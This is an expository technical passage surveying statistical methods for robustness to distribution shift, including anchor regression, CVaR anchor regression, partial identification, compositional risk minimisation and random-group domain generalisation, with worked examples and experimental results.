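Anchor regression protects against a smaller set of shifts when the anchor is measured with error. The data may contain only a rough record, or proxy, of an influence such as smoking habits or income. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) analyzed this case in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*. Let the influence have variance 1, and let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the influence, the rest being measurement error. A learner who sets γ expects protection against shifts whose average square is at most γ, but the proxy lowers that limit to 1 + (γ − 1)ρ. With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the limit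 is 3. A larger γ would make up for the loss, but ρ cannot be estimated from one proxy alone. With several influences, raising γ generally cannot recover exactly the intended set, and an influence that leaves no trace in the proxy gets no more protection than least squares provides. Oberst and colleagues show that two proxies with independent errors recover the full guarantee, provided that each responds to every influence.

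Small groups also limit the effect of γ. On average, the square of a group's estimated mean residual exceeds the true square by the residual variance divided by the group's size. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, points out that with equal groups of n examples, the effective penalty cannot exceed n, however large γ is. With 25 patients from each hospital, the method cannot protect against shifts larger than about five times the typical training shift.

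### Intensive care

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of anchor regression so far, on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. The researchers predicted creatinine levels (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead and blood lactate levels 4 hours ahead, as well as acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours. The anchor was the database each patient came from.

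Londschien and colleagues trained on six databases and tested on each of the six with models trained on the other five. They used the remaining three only for testing because these differed most from the rest: a Chinese children's hospital, patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. Besides linear anchor regression, they applied the same penalty to boosted decision trees, for which no comparable guarantee exists.

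With γ above 1, the boosted trees' squared error in predicting creatinine fell by about 1% on four databases and about 3% on the children's hospital. The linear model's error fell by 1% to 3% on three databases. For kidney injury, a score for predicting rare events improved by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on the children's hospital. These gains were measured on the test data at favourable values of γ, so a learner who had to choose γ in advance might gain less.

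Londschien and colleagues also counted how many patients the target hospital would need to train a model, using only its own data, to match the imported one. On several databases the anchor penalty roughly doubled that number. At the children's hospital, however, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match a model trained on the six large databases. A hospital that can collect some labelled data usually gains more from refitting the imported model on them than from the penalty.

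The study also shows how hard it is to choose γ. Leaving out one training database at a time and picking the γ with the lowest average error usually gave a value between 1 and 4. That is reasonable for databases like the training ones but too small for the three unusual ones. Choosing the γ with the lowest worst-case error does not solve the problem, because patients in some databases are harder to predict than in others. Errors differed between databases by much more than the penalty could change them, so the database with the highest error was not necessarily the most shifted. Making the ordinary regularisation penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger also made the best γ about ten times smaller, which the theory does not explain.

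The penalty still helped when the anchor was a patient's diagnosis codes, which doctors usually assign at the end of the stay. These codes partly depend on the patient's condition, so they violate the assumption that the anchor is exogenous. Londschien and colleagues interpret the result as robustness to violated assumptions. Some of the gain may also come from something other than the mechanism in the theorem.

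### Rare shifts

Ordinary anchor regression averages over groups, so a large shift in a few of them barely affects the shape of the ellipsoid. Londschien's CVaR anchor regression replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their average over the worst fraction α of the data. This tail average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. The residual variances still enter as an ordinary average:

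Σ wₑ · Varₑ(Y − bX) + γ · CVaR_α(mₑ(b)²).

At α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. When α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, Londschien proves that the objective equals the worst risk over √γ times the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives.

A convex hull thus again describes exactly what a method covers, but it is a hull of shifts, not distributions. For example, a shift of 0.5 lies between shifts of 0 and 1, although the distribution of a group with that shift is not a mixture of the other two groups' distributions.

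In one of Londschien's examples with two inputs, 90% of the data come from groups shifted by ±(1, 0), and the rest from groups shifted by ±(0, 3). The average squared shift is 0.9 in each direction, so ordinary anchor regression protects against shifts within a circle. The circle needs a radius of 3 to cover the rare groups, which requires γ = 10. It then also covers a shift of (3, 0), three times larger than any training shift in that direction. CVaR anchor regression with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 covers only the diamond whose corners are the four training shifts.

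The inputs share hidden causes with the outcome, and the outcome's own noise has variance 2 in the common groups and 1 in the rare ones. The lowest-objective predictors have these risks:

| Method | Common groups | Rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR version does better than ordinary anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of group. Group DRO hardly differs from ERM, because the extra noise in the common groups makes their risk as high as that of the shifted groups. The CVaR penalty is aimed at shifts and reduces their effect, with some loss of accuracy in the common groups.

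The guarantee uses the average noise level, so it may not hold for a group that is noisier than average. In this example, the CVaR predictor's objective is 3.35, but its risk in the common groups is 3.45.

If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the CVaR version is equivalent to ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ, but its estimates are more variable. It therefore helps only when the shifts are irregular or the linear model is wrong. Londschien tested it on New York taxi fares, with the 261 pickup zones as groups. He trained on about six million trips from July 2019 and tested on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth at a similar overall error.

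### Directions that no training group reveals

All these guarantees hold only for shifts within the span of the training shifts. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do outside that span. They assume that one training group is unshifted, so the other groups' shifts can be measured.

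The difficulty is that training data determine β only along the training shifts. Let α be any vector at right angles to all of them. Then αX = αN in the training groups, since αA is zero, and we can rewrite the outcome equation as

Y = (β + α)X + (U − αN).

The new error term is still independent of A, so this model is equally valid, with different coefficients but the same training data. The two models give different results once a test group moves along α. Statisticians call β partially identified in this case, meaning the data narrow it down to a set of values rather than a single one.

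The set has no limits unless the learner assumes some, so Kostin and colleagues assume that β has length at most C. Write β_S for the part of β along the training shifts, which the data do determine. The unknown part then has length at most K = √(C² − |β_S|²). Suppose the test group may shift by up to strength γ in the old directions, whose relative sizes are in a matrix M, and by up to γ′ in new ones. Both strengths measure squared shifts. Write b_new for the part of the predictor b that lies along the new directions. Its risk under the worst such shift and the worst β that fits the training data is

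R(b; P₀) + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM(β_S − b) + γ′(K + |b_new|)²,

where P₀ is the unshifted group. The first two terms are the objective of anchor regression in another form. The third comes from not knowing β. The unknown coefficient may point in the opposite direction to the predictor's, and the errors then add up.

If γ′ is large enough, the lowest value that any predictor can reach is

γ′K² + the minimum of the first two terms over predictors with b_new = 0.

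As γ grows, the second part levels off, because a predictor can use β_S itself in the old directions and lose nothing there. The first part grows without limit in proportion to γ′, and more data from the same groups would not reduce it, as with the two worlds that share all their training data.

A case with one input shows why the best predictor stops using new directions. Suppose no training group shifts the input, N has variance 1, and the training data give a regression slope of 1 with a residual variance of 1. Nobody knows how much of this slope is causal and how much comes from a hidden cause, except that β lies between −2 and 2. The worst-case risk of slope b, for b of at least zero, is

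1 + (1 − b)² + γ′(2 + b)².

The slope that minimises it is (1 − 2γ′)/(1 + γ′) up to γ′ = 0.5, and zero after that.

| Strength of the new shift, γ′ | Best slope | Lowest worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 18 | 37 |

Using the input reduces the risk on unshifted data by at most 1, whatever the value of γ′. The penalty for possibly having the wrong sign grows with γ′ and outweighs this gain when γ′ is large enough. Kostin and colleagues describe the best predictor as abstaining in these directions when the shift is strong. For weaker shifts, it uses them partly, so it lies between least squares and abstaining. This resembles the maximin rule for mixed outcome rules, which predicts zero when the groups' effects could have either sign.

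Anchor regression has the same slope as least squares in this example because its penalty acts only along the training shifts. When all test shifts are new, its worst-case risk grows as fast as that of ERM. Kostin and colleagues prove this more generally and suggest that it is one reason methods designed for robustness often fail to beat ERM.

Abstaining protects against the worst β, but it can increase the risk when β is harmless. If the slope of 1 in the example is entirely causal, least squares has a risk of 1 at any shift, while a slope of zero has a risk of 6 at γ′ = 4. The learner also has to supply C, γ′ and the likely directions. It could learn the size and direction of the shift from unlabelled test inputs, but not the missing part of β.

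### Gene knockouts

Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of the activity of 622 genes in single cells, some unmodified and some with one gene knocked out. They chose 28 genes as outcomes and predicted each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each outcome had three possible training sets, each combining unmodified cells with cells in which a different one of the three input genes was knocked out. Each training set therefore included shifts in roughly one direction out of three.

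Each training set had four test sets, in which 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from knockouts of the other two input genes. This gave 12 pairs of training and test sets for each outcome, and 336 combinations in all. The distance of the test cells from the average unmodified cell was also varied, as a stand-in for the strength of the shift. The mean squared errors, averaged over outcomes and training sets, were on a scale of about 0.1 to 0.5.

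When there were no new directions, anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also uses differences in variance between groups, performed best. When 33% or more of the cells came from new knockouts, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the predictor that minimises the worst-case formula had the lowest error. Its advantage grew with the share of new knockouts. As the shifts became stronger, its error stayed fairly stable, while the error of the earlier robust methods rose considerably.

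Simulations that followed the linear model exactly matched the theory. With shifts only in old directions, the error of both robust methods levelled off, while that of least squares kept rising. With new directions, every method's error rose in proportion to γ′, but much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares. The gene data are stronger evidence because real knockouts need not follow the linear model. They are still a favourable case for the linear model, because there were only three inputs and an experimenter deliberately shifted one gene at a time.

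### How many groups are enough?

A group with a fixed shift adds at most one new direction to the span, so with d inputs it takes about d shifted groups to cover every direction. Kostin and colleagues note that protection against arbitrary shifts requires a number of groups proportional to d. Fewer can be enough if A varies within a group, because one group then adds several directions.

Similar requirements on the number of groups apply to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for one classifier that suits every group. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that it works for linear models if the number of groups grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the matrix that computes the features. They call this result pessimistic because two groups were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models.

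*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a sharper threshold for the number of training groups. In its model, some features have the same link to the label in every group, and dₑ spurious features have averages that depend on both the label and the group. With more than dₑ training groups, any linear features that satisfy IRM's condition and are used by the final classifier exclude the spurious ones. With dₑ groups or fewer, some features that include spurious ones satisfy the condition and have a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM will select them.

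A small example shows where the threshold comes from. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let two spurious features z₁ and z₂ be independent and normal with variance 1. Their averages are (y, 0) in one training group and (0, y) in the other. Each feature's average changes between the groups, but the sum z₁ + z₂ has average y and variance 2 in both, so it looks invariant. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum errs 24% of the time in either group. In a new group where the averages are (−y, −y), it errs 92% of the time. A third training group with averages (y, y) would show that the sum is not invariant, because its average there is 2y. No other combination of the two features looks both useful and invariant in all three groups.

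Adding training groups does not always help. The practical version of IRM replaces the full condition with a simpler one, that multiplying the predictor's output by a number slightly above or below 1 must not reduce the loss in any training group. Kamath and colleagues studied this version on their two-bit form of Colored MNIST. For a fixed predictor, the simpler condition is F + pG = 0, where p is the group's rate of disagreement between colour and label, and F and G do not depend on the group. If the condition holds for two different values of p, then F and G are both zero, so it holds for every p. Further groups therefore add no constraint on this task, yet some predictors that satisfy the condition still rely on colour. Kamath and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference between the simpler condition and true invariance, not to a lack of representative groups.

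## New combinations of known attributes

Shifts add up in a linear model, so training groups that each shift one input also inform the learner about a group in which both inputs shift. A similar idea applies to groups defined by attributes, such as the bird and the background in Waterbirds. The standard version of that benchmark has at least a few training images of every pairing. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder version in which one pairing, such as waterbirds on land, has no training images. It assumes that every attribute value still appears somewhere in training and that images of a given pairing have the same distribution in training and at test time, so only the proportions of the pairings change, with at least one rising from zero.

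ERM and group DRO do not penalise a classifier for errors on a combination of attributes that is missing from the training data. If the training data contain no waterbirds on land, a classifier that labels every bird on land a landbird makes no mistakes on the training images of birds on land, but it mislabels every waterbird on land.

### Additive energies

Write z = (z₁, …, zₘ) for a group's attribute values. Mahajan and colleagues assume that the inputs in each group have an additive energy distribution:

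p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ)) / Z(z).

Each energy Eᵢ depends on the input and on one attribute value, and it is low when the two fit together. The partition function Z(z) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because the exponential turns the sum into a product, an image is likely in the group of waterbirds on land only if it fits both "waterbird" and "land". The energies can be almost any functions, so a single group's distribution can be very complicated, but no energy can depend on both the bird attribute and the background attribute.

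This restriction determines the missing group. Take logarithms and add up the three known groups with weights 1, −1 and 1:

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | waterbird, water) + constant.

The energies for "landbird" and "water" each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel, leaving only the energies for "waterbird" and "land". So the missing density is the product of two known densities divided by a third, rescaled to sum to 1. Equivalently, replacing water with land multiplies an image's probability by the same factor for both kinds of bird, up to a constant, and the two landbird densities give that factor.

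The weights sum to 1, as in an affine combination of distributions, but they apply to log-densities, so the new group's distribution need not lie in the convex or affine hull of the training distributions. Mahajan and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that assumes it does.

Their illustration has two attributes, each equal to −1 or +1. The input has two independent coordinates with variance 1 and mean (z₁, z₂). The training data contain the groups (+1, +1), (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) in equal shares, and (−1, −1) is missing. Multiply the densities of (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) and divide by the density of (+1, +1). The result is a normal density with mean

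(−1, +1) + (+1, −1) − (+1, +1) = (−1, −1),

which is exactly the missing group.

Applying the same weights to the densities gives a function that is negative around (1, 1). No other weights work either, because a normal density is never a weighted sum of the densities of other, distinct normal groups. The missing group is also far from the convex hull. Both coordinates are negative in 71% of its cases but in at most 13% of any training group's, so its total variation distance from every mixture of the training groups is at least 0.57. The coverage constant is also infinite.

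To predict the first attribute, the best classifier for the training mixture answers −1 only if e^(−2x₁) > 1 + e^(−2x₂). This requires x₁ to be below x₂, which happens in only half of the missing group's cases, so the classifier is wrong there more than half the time. If all four groups are equally common, the best classifier uses only the sign of x₁ and is right 84% of the time in every group. The product formula gives the missing group's density, so this classifier can be derived without any examples from that group.

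### The discrete affine hull

To find which groups the formula can reach, Mahajan and colleagues write each attribute as a one-hot code, a list with a 1 in the position of its value and 0 elsewhere. Waterbird is [1, 0], landbird [0, 1], water [1, 0] and land [0, 1]. Joining the two codes gives [1, 0, 0, 1] for a waterbird on land, and

[1, 0, 0, 1] = [0, 1, 0, 1] − [0, 1, 1, 0] + [1, 0, 1, 0].

The discrete affine hull of the training groups contains every combination whose code is a weighted sum of the training codes, with weights that sum to 1 and may be negative. By their Theorem 1, a model with additive energies that exactly matches the density of every training group also matches the density of every group in the discrete affine hull. The proof repeats the cancellation above. In each training group, the learned and true total energies differ only by an amount that does not depend on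 x. A new group's total energy is a weighted sum of the training groups' totals, so its learned and true values also differ only by a constant, which the partition function absorbs.

With two attributes, a table with a row for each bird type and a column for each background shows which groups are in the hull. Two training cells are linked if they share a row or a column, and chains of linked cells form clusters. The hull consists of every pairing of a row and a column from the same cluster. Any three cells of the Waterbirds table form one cluster, so the fourth is in the hull. If the training data contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the two cells would not be linked, and the hull would contain only those two.

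Additivity alone does not let a learner go further than this. In the two-cell case, adding any function α(x) to the energy of "waterbird" and subtracting it from the energy of "water" leaves the distribution of waterbirds on water the same but changes that of waterbirds on land. If every waterbird photograph has blue in it, for instance, a learner cannot tell from the training data whether the blue comes from the bird or the water. Mahajan and colleagues use this trick to prove that a model can match every training group and still be wrong outside the hull. They choose α to make the new density uniform, which is impossible for inputs of unbounded range, but any α that varies with x and keeps Z finite would work.

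The limit holds when the learner knows nothing else about the energies. Suppose the learner also knew which pixels show the bird, and that the bird's energy depends only on those pixels and the background's energy only on the rest. The two training cells would then be enough, because the learner could get the waterbird from images of waterbirds on water and the land background from images of landbirds on land.

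### How many combinations are enough

With m attributes of d values each, there are dᵐ combinations, but their codes span only m(d − 1) dimensions. A learner therefore needs at least m(d − 1) + 1 combinations, and that many are enough if they are well chosen, for example by changing one attribute at a time from a fixed starting point. Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and 46 can be enough.

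Theorem 3 covers combinations drawn at random. In the version proved in the paper's appendix, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) draws put every combination in the hull with probability at least 1 − 1/c. In the same example, about 1,660 draws, less than 2% of the number of combinations, are enough for a 90% chance. The proof tracks the dimension of the hull as combinations are drawn. While the hull contains fewer than half of all combinations, each draw has at least an even chance of landing outside it and adding a dimension. Later, draws that add a dimension become rarer, and waiting for the last few dimensions contributes the d ln d term. The bound is useless for small tables, since it requires 148 draws for the four Waterbirds groups.

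In simulations with normally distributed data, far fewer combinations were enough. With two attributes of 10 to 50 values each, training on 20% of the combinations gave about 90% accuracy on one attribute, within ten points of the accuracy from training on all combinations. With seven to nine yes/no attributes, training on 10% of the combinations also came within ten points.

### Compositional risk minimisation

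Using the product formula directly would require a model of the density of images, and Z(z) is an integral over all possible images, which nobody can compute. Mahajan and colleagues get around this by training a classifier that predicts the whole combination from the image. By Bayes' rule, if the energies are additive, the probability of combination z given x is proportional to the exponential of

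−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ) + log p(z) − B(z),

where p(z) is the share of the training data in group z, and the offset B(z) stands in for log Z(z). Their method, compositional risk minimisation (CRM), has two steps.

In the first step, a network learns the energies, and a table learns one offset for each training group, by ordinary ERM with cross-entropy loss. The second step adapts the classifier to the test population. It replaces p(z) with the shares expected at test time, which the method sets equal in the absence of other information, and it computes a new offset for every combination, including those missing from training:

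B*(z) = log of the average, over training inputs x, of exp(−E(x, z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(−E(x, z′) − B(z′)).

Here E(x, z) is the total energy, and the sum runs over the training groups z′. If the learned energies and offsets are exact, this sum is the density p(x) of the pooled training data. Averaging exp(−E)/p(x) over inputs drawn from p(x) gives the integral of exp(−E), which is Z(z). So the new offset is the logarithm of the missing partition function, calculated by importance weighting using only training inputs. To predict the bird, CRM sums the probabilities of all combinations that contain it.

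Theorem 2 shows that CRM outputs the correct probability of every combination in the test population if the energies are additive, the test groups lie in the discrete affine hull, the learner knows their shares, and the classifier from the first step gives the right probabilities at every possible input.

The last condition is the most demanding. In the example with normal groups, about 10% of the training inputs have two negative coordinates, so the training data cover part of the region where the missing group lies. Photographs of different groups hardly overlap. The product formula divides by the probability of the image among landbirds on water, which is practically zero for a photograph of a waterbird on land. The network's outputs for such a photograph are an extrapolation and cannot be checked with any amount of data from the other three groups. Experiments are needed to determine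 whether real networks extrapolate well enough.

### Experiments with a missing group

Mahajan and colleagues took five benchmarks that contain every combination and removed one group at a time from the training and validation data, leaving the test data unchanged. A sixth benchmark, NICO++, has 60 classes in six contexts. Its training data already lacked 23 of the 360 combinations, so they removed these from the validation data too. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks and tried five random settings for each method. They ranked the settings by average accuracy over the validation groups, so the missing groups could not influence the choice.

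The table gives the worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the choice of missing group and over three runs. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and CivilComments contains online comments that mention different demographic groups. The best of the seven baselines varied by benchmark. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI it was supervised logit adjustment, which corrects a classifier's scores for how often each label occurs with each background.

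| Data | ERM | Group DRO | Best baseline | CRM | CRM with the learned offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 55.7% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 58.9% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 58.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 30.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 52.4% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 31.0% |

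Group DRO performs much worse when a group is missing from the training data. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 87.3% with all four groups to 42.3% with one missing, while CRM's fell from 86.0% to 78.7%.

The comparison with logit adjustment is much closer. CRM's 1.4-point lead on Waterbirds is about the size of the standard errors. CRM scored 83.7% and logit adjustment 79.3% when waterbirds on land were missing, but CRM scored 73.0% and logit adjustment 78.7% when landbirds on water were missing. Mahajan and colleagues correctly stress that CRM's worst result over the four choices of missing group, 73.0%, is better than the worst result of any baseline. But logit adjustment's worst result, 69.0%, came with waterbirds on water missing, so the two figures come from different tasks.

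The evidence from CelebA is stronger. With blond men missing from the training data, CRM scored 88.0%, group DRO 51.7% and ERM 27.7%. The researchers also added three attributes (glasses, hats and earrings), making 32 groups. With one group missing, CRM then averaged 63.2% and the best baseline 34.3%. The baselines treated gender and the three new attributes as a single attribute with 16 values, so they could not use data on one combination to learn about another.

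Training never adjusts the offset of a missing group, since it has no examples from that group. Keeping the learned offsets lowered worst-group accuracy by 9 to 28 points, as the last column of the table shows, so changing the proportions without recomputing the offsets is not enough.

Theorem 2 requires the true test proportions, but using them in CRM on CelebA instead of equal proportions raised average accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3% and cut worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1%. Blond men are rare, so a classifier given the true proportions will usually do better on average by predicting another hair colour for a man. Equal proportions protect the worst group better, even though they don't match the test set.

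The NICO++ results are weak evidence that CRM helps. Its lowest accuracy on any combination is five points higher than ERM's, with standard errors of 4.3 and 2.3 points, and their average accuracies are almost the same (84.7% and 85.0%). There are only about 49 test images per combination, so the lowest of 360 accuracies is a noisy measure, and the combination with the lowest accuracy need not be one of the 23 missing from training. The hull is unlikely to be the obstacle, because 337 of the 360 cells are filled and the table is almost certainly linked.

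CRM also did worse than some other methods when the training data included all groups. On MetaShift, group DRO reached 80.7% and CRM 74.7%. On Waterbirds, logit adjustment reached 89.7% and CRM 86.0%.

### Additive functions and decoders

Additivity also helps when a learner predicts a number from the attributes. Suppose the true rule is a sum f₁(z₁) + … + fₘ(zₘ). If drug A lowers blood pressure by 5 points and drug B by 8, the two together lower it by 13. If the predictor is also a sum of this form, its error on the pair is its error for A alone, plus its error for B alone, minus its error for neither drug. When the training data consist of these three groups in equal numbers, the squared error on the pair is at most nine times the mean squared error in training. This bound holds even though no training patient took both drugs, which makes the coverage constant infinite.

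Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a general result of this kind for predictors that are sums of arbitrary functions, each of one feature or a small set of features. The distribution of each feature must stay about the same at test time, but the features can occur together in very different ways. Such predictors extrapolate if the covariance matrix of the features is well-conditioned, meaning that no weighted sum of the features is nearly constant in training. If bird and background always matched, one would determine the other and the condition would fail, as it does in the table with two unlinked cells.

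Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, apply additivity to generating images without attribute labels. Their model encodes each image as a list of numbers divided into blocks, such as the positions of two objects. A decoder turns each block into an image and adds the images up. Under their conditions, a model that reconstructs the training images perfectly has found the true blocks, up to their order and a relabelling of the values within each block. The decoder is then also correct for unseen combinations of block values, as long as each value appeared somewhere in training. They call this Cartesian-product extrapolation, a term Mahajan and colleagues also use for a classifier that handles every combination of known attribute values.

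One experiment tested this on images of two balls that move up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. An additive decoder could still generate images with both balls high, but an ordinary decoder could not. On such images, the additive model averaged 89.5 and the ordinary one 73.7 on a 0-to-100 score of how well the learned latent variables tracked the balls' heights.

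The theorem requires the training combinations to form one connected region, much as the cells of a table must be linked. If they fall into separate regions, a model may use the same number for the left ball in one region and the right ball in another. Scores dropped when Lachapelle and colleagues broke this condition. The Cartesian product can also contain combinations that make no sense, and the decoder then generates unreasonable images.

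Additive decoders cannot represent one ball hiding part of another, so the researchers removed such images from the data in which the balls also moved sideways. Mahajan and colleagues point out the wider limitation that an object's shape, size and colour all affect the same pixels, and their effects do not add up pixel by pixel. An additive decoder also gives one image per combination of values, while an additive energy distribution gives a distribution of images. Both models fit if each attribute controls its own pixels.

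### When attributes interact

Photographs of real birds would probably violate the additive assumption. Waterbirds on water often swim with their legs hidden, while waterbirds on land stand with their legs showing. The background has much less effect on whether a landbird's legs are visible. The factor learned from landbirds is then wrong for waterbirds, and the product formula predicts too few pictures of waterbirds with visible legs. The Waterbirds benchmark, however, is an unusually favourable test because researchers pasted its birds onto separately chosen backgrounds, so neither affects the other. The gains on CelebA are stronger evidence because its photographs show real people.

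With one of four groups missing, an interaction cannot be detected from the training data, because additive energies can reproduce almost any three densities exactly. In the example with normal groups, suppose the two attributes interact so that the missing group's mean is (3, 3) instead of (−1, −1). The training data would be the same, but the classifier that uses the sign of x₁ would classify about 0.1% of that group correctly, compared with 84% under additivity.

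In larger tables, four training groups may form the corners of a rectangle, with two values of each attribute. Additivity then predicts any one of their densities from the other three, and the learner can check the prediction against the data. A linked table with r rows, c columns and s filled cells gives s − (r + c − 1) independent checks. For NICO++, that is 337 − 65 = 272. Passing these checks makes additivity more plausible for the empty cells but does not prove it there.

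A learner can also allow some interactions if it has more training groups. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) study models in which the attributes change the distribution of hidden concepts, and a function shared by all groups turns the concepts into observations. Like Mahajan and colleagues, they analyze differences of log-densities, here between a given attribute setting and a reference setting. Two models that agree on the observed settings also agree on a new one exactly when the equations that link these differences extend to it. One corollary allows interactions within fixed small sets of attributes if the training data include the corresponding combinations.

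Three yes/no attributes that interact only in pairs show how this works. Write L₁₁₀ for the log-density of the group that has the first two attributes and lacks the third, and so on. Then, up to a constant,

L₁₁₁ = L₁₁₀ + L₁₀₁ + L₀₁₁ − L₁₀₀ − L₀₁₀ − L₀₀₁ + L₀₀₀.

The learner needs seven of the eight groups, compared with four without interactions. Ten yes/no attributes give 1,024 groups, of which the learner needs 11 without interactions, 56 with interactions between pairs, and all 1,024 if any set of attributes can interact. Errors grow too, because an error in any log-density on the right passes into the prediction.

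*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* obtains interactions from even less data, by using the noise in the outcomes. In the training data only one input is active at a time, as when each patient takes a single drug, and the task is to predict the outcome for several drugs together. Averages from such data cannot reveal an interaction. The method, DExtrI, assumes that

Y = f₁(X₁) + … + f_p(X_p) + g(β₁X₁ + … + β_pX_p + h(ε)),

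possibly with several terms like g. The noise ε enters inside the curved function g, so the outcomes of unusual patients show how g behaves beyond the doses tested.

For example, let Y = exp(X₁ + X₂ + ε), where ε is normal with variance 1 and each drug has a dose of 0 or 2. The median outcome is 1 without drugs, 7.4 with either drug alone and 54.6 with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 13.8. But 2.3% of patients on one drug have ε above 2 and therefore outcomes above 54.6. A learner that fits the whole distribution of outcomes can use these to infer the shape of g. If the noise were added after g, as in ordinary regression, single-drug data would contain no information about g beyond a dose of 2.

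The guarantee requires the interaction part to rise or fall strictly with ε. The paper reports that DExtrI generalises to unseen combinations in simulations, drug screens and the tuning of machine-learning models. However, its neural networks do not enforce all the assumptions, and the single-input data are little help in judging whether the chosen number of interaction terms is right. Checking that number would require some outcomes from real combinations.

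## Groups drawn at random from a population

A learner does not need conditions on distributions, shifts or attributes if the training groups are drawn at random from a population. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, developed this approach for flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual cells in a blood sample. A pathologist has to separate lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the other cells before diagnosing leukaemia. Each patient is a group, because the distribution of cells varies from patient to patient. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the distributions of past patients and the next one are independent draws from a population of distributions.

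If the training groups and the new group are drawn at random from the same population, the new group's distribution can lie outside both the convex and affine hulls of the training distributions. Suppose every group in the population is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the means vary continuously. The new group's distribution will almost never be a mixture or an affine combination of the training distributions, even though the random-sampling assumption holds exactly.

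### Average risk over new groups

Blanchard and colleagues bound a predictor's risk averaged over all groups in the population. Risk is linear in the distribution, so if a predictor treats every group alike, this average equals its risk on the population's average distribution. Pooled data from many random groups of equal size approximates that distribution, so ERM is a natural method here.

With N training groups of n examples each, one part of their bound shrinks as n grows, but another shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, however large n is. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), a later and fuller treatment, includes the term √(log(1/δ)/2N) for losses between 0 and 1, where δ is the probability that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.12 for 100 groups and 0.39 for 10. Unlike the near-hull bound, theirs does not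 include a distance to the test group that the learner cannot measure.

A low average error across groups does not guarantee a low error in a particular group. If a predictor errs on 5% of patients in 95% of hospitals and on 60% in the rest, its average error across hospitals is 7.75%.

Blanchard and colleagues also give the predictor the new group's unlabelled inputs, which can reveal what kind of group it is. In the earlier anchor regression example, a shift A moves the input X, and the best prediction within a group is 2X − A. The group's average input is A, so a learner with data from many groups can discover this formula and apply it to a new group without labels. The formula's risk is 3 at every shift, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient. More generally, if a group's input distribution determines its outcome rule, the predictor with the lowest average risk is also the best for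 almost every group.

In a test on blood samples, the method trained on 10 patients and misclassified 2.29% of the cells of 25 others, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on the pooled data. That difference is too small to show that the extra information helped. According to *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), this line of work left open when the approach works and how to detect when it fails.

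### The counting argument

A different guarantee concerns the next group's risk instead of the average risk across groups. Suppose we measure a fixed predictor's risk on 19 random groups that were not used to choose it, then draw a 20th group from the same population. Because all 20 groups are independent draws, the new one is no more likely than any other to have the highest risk, so the probability that its risk exceeds all 19 others is at most 1/20, or 5%.

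This holds wherever the new group's distribution lies, and for any loss and any kind of data, because the argument only requires comparing the 20 risks, not the distributions. With m held-out groups, the probability that the new risk exceeds the k-th highest held-out risk is at most k/(m + 1). A learner with 99 held-out groups can therefore use the fifth-highest risk as a 95% upper limit, which is less sensitive to one very unusual group than the highest risk is.

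The training groups cannot take the place of the held-out ones, because a large network's risk on them may be close to zero.

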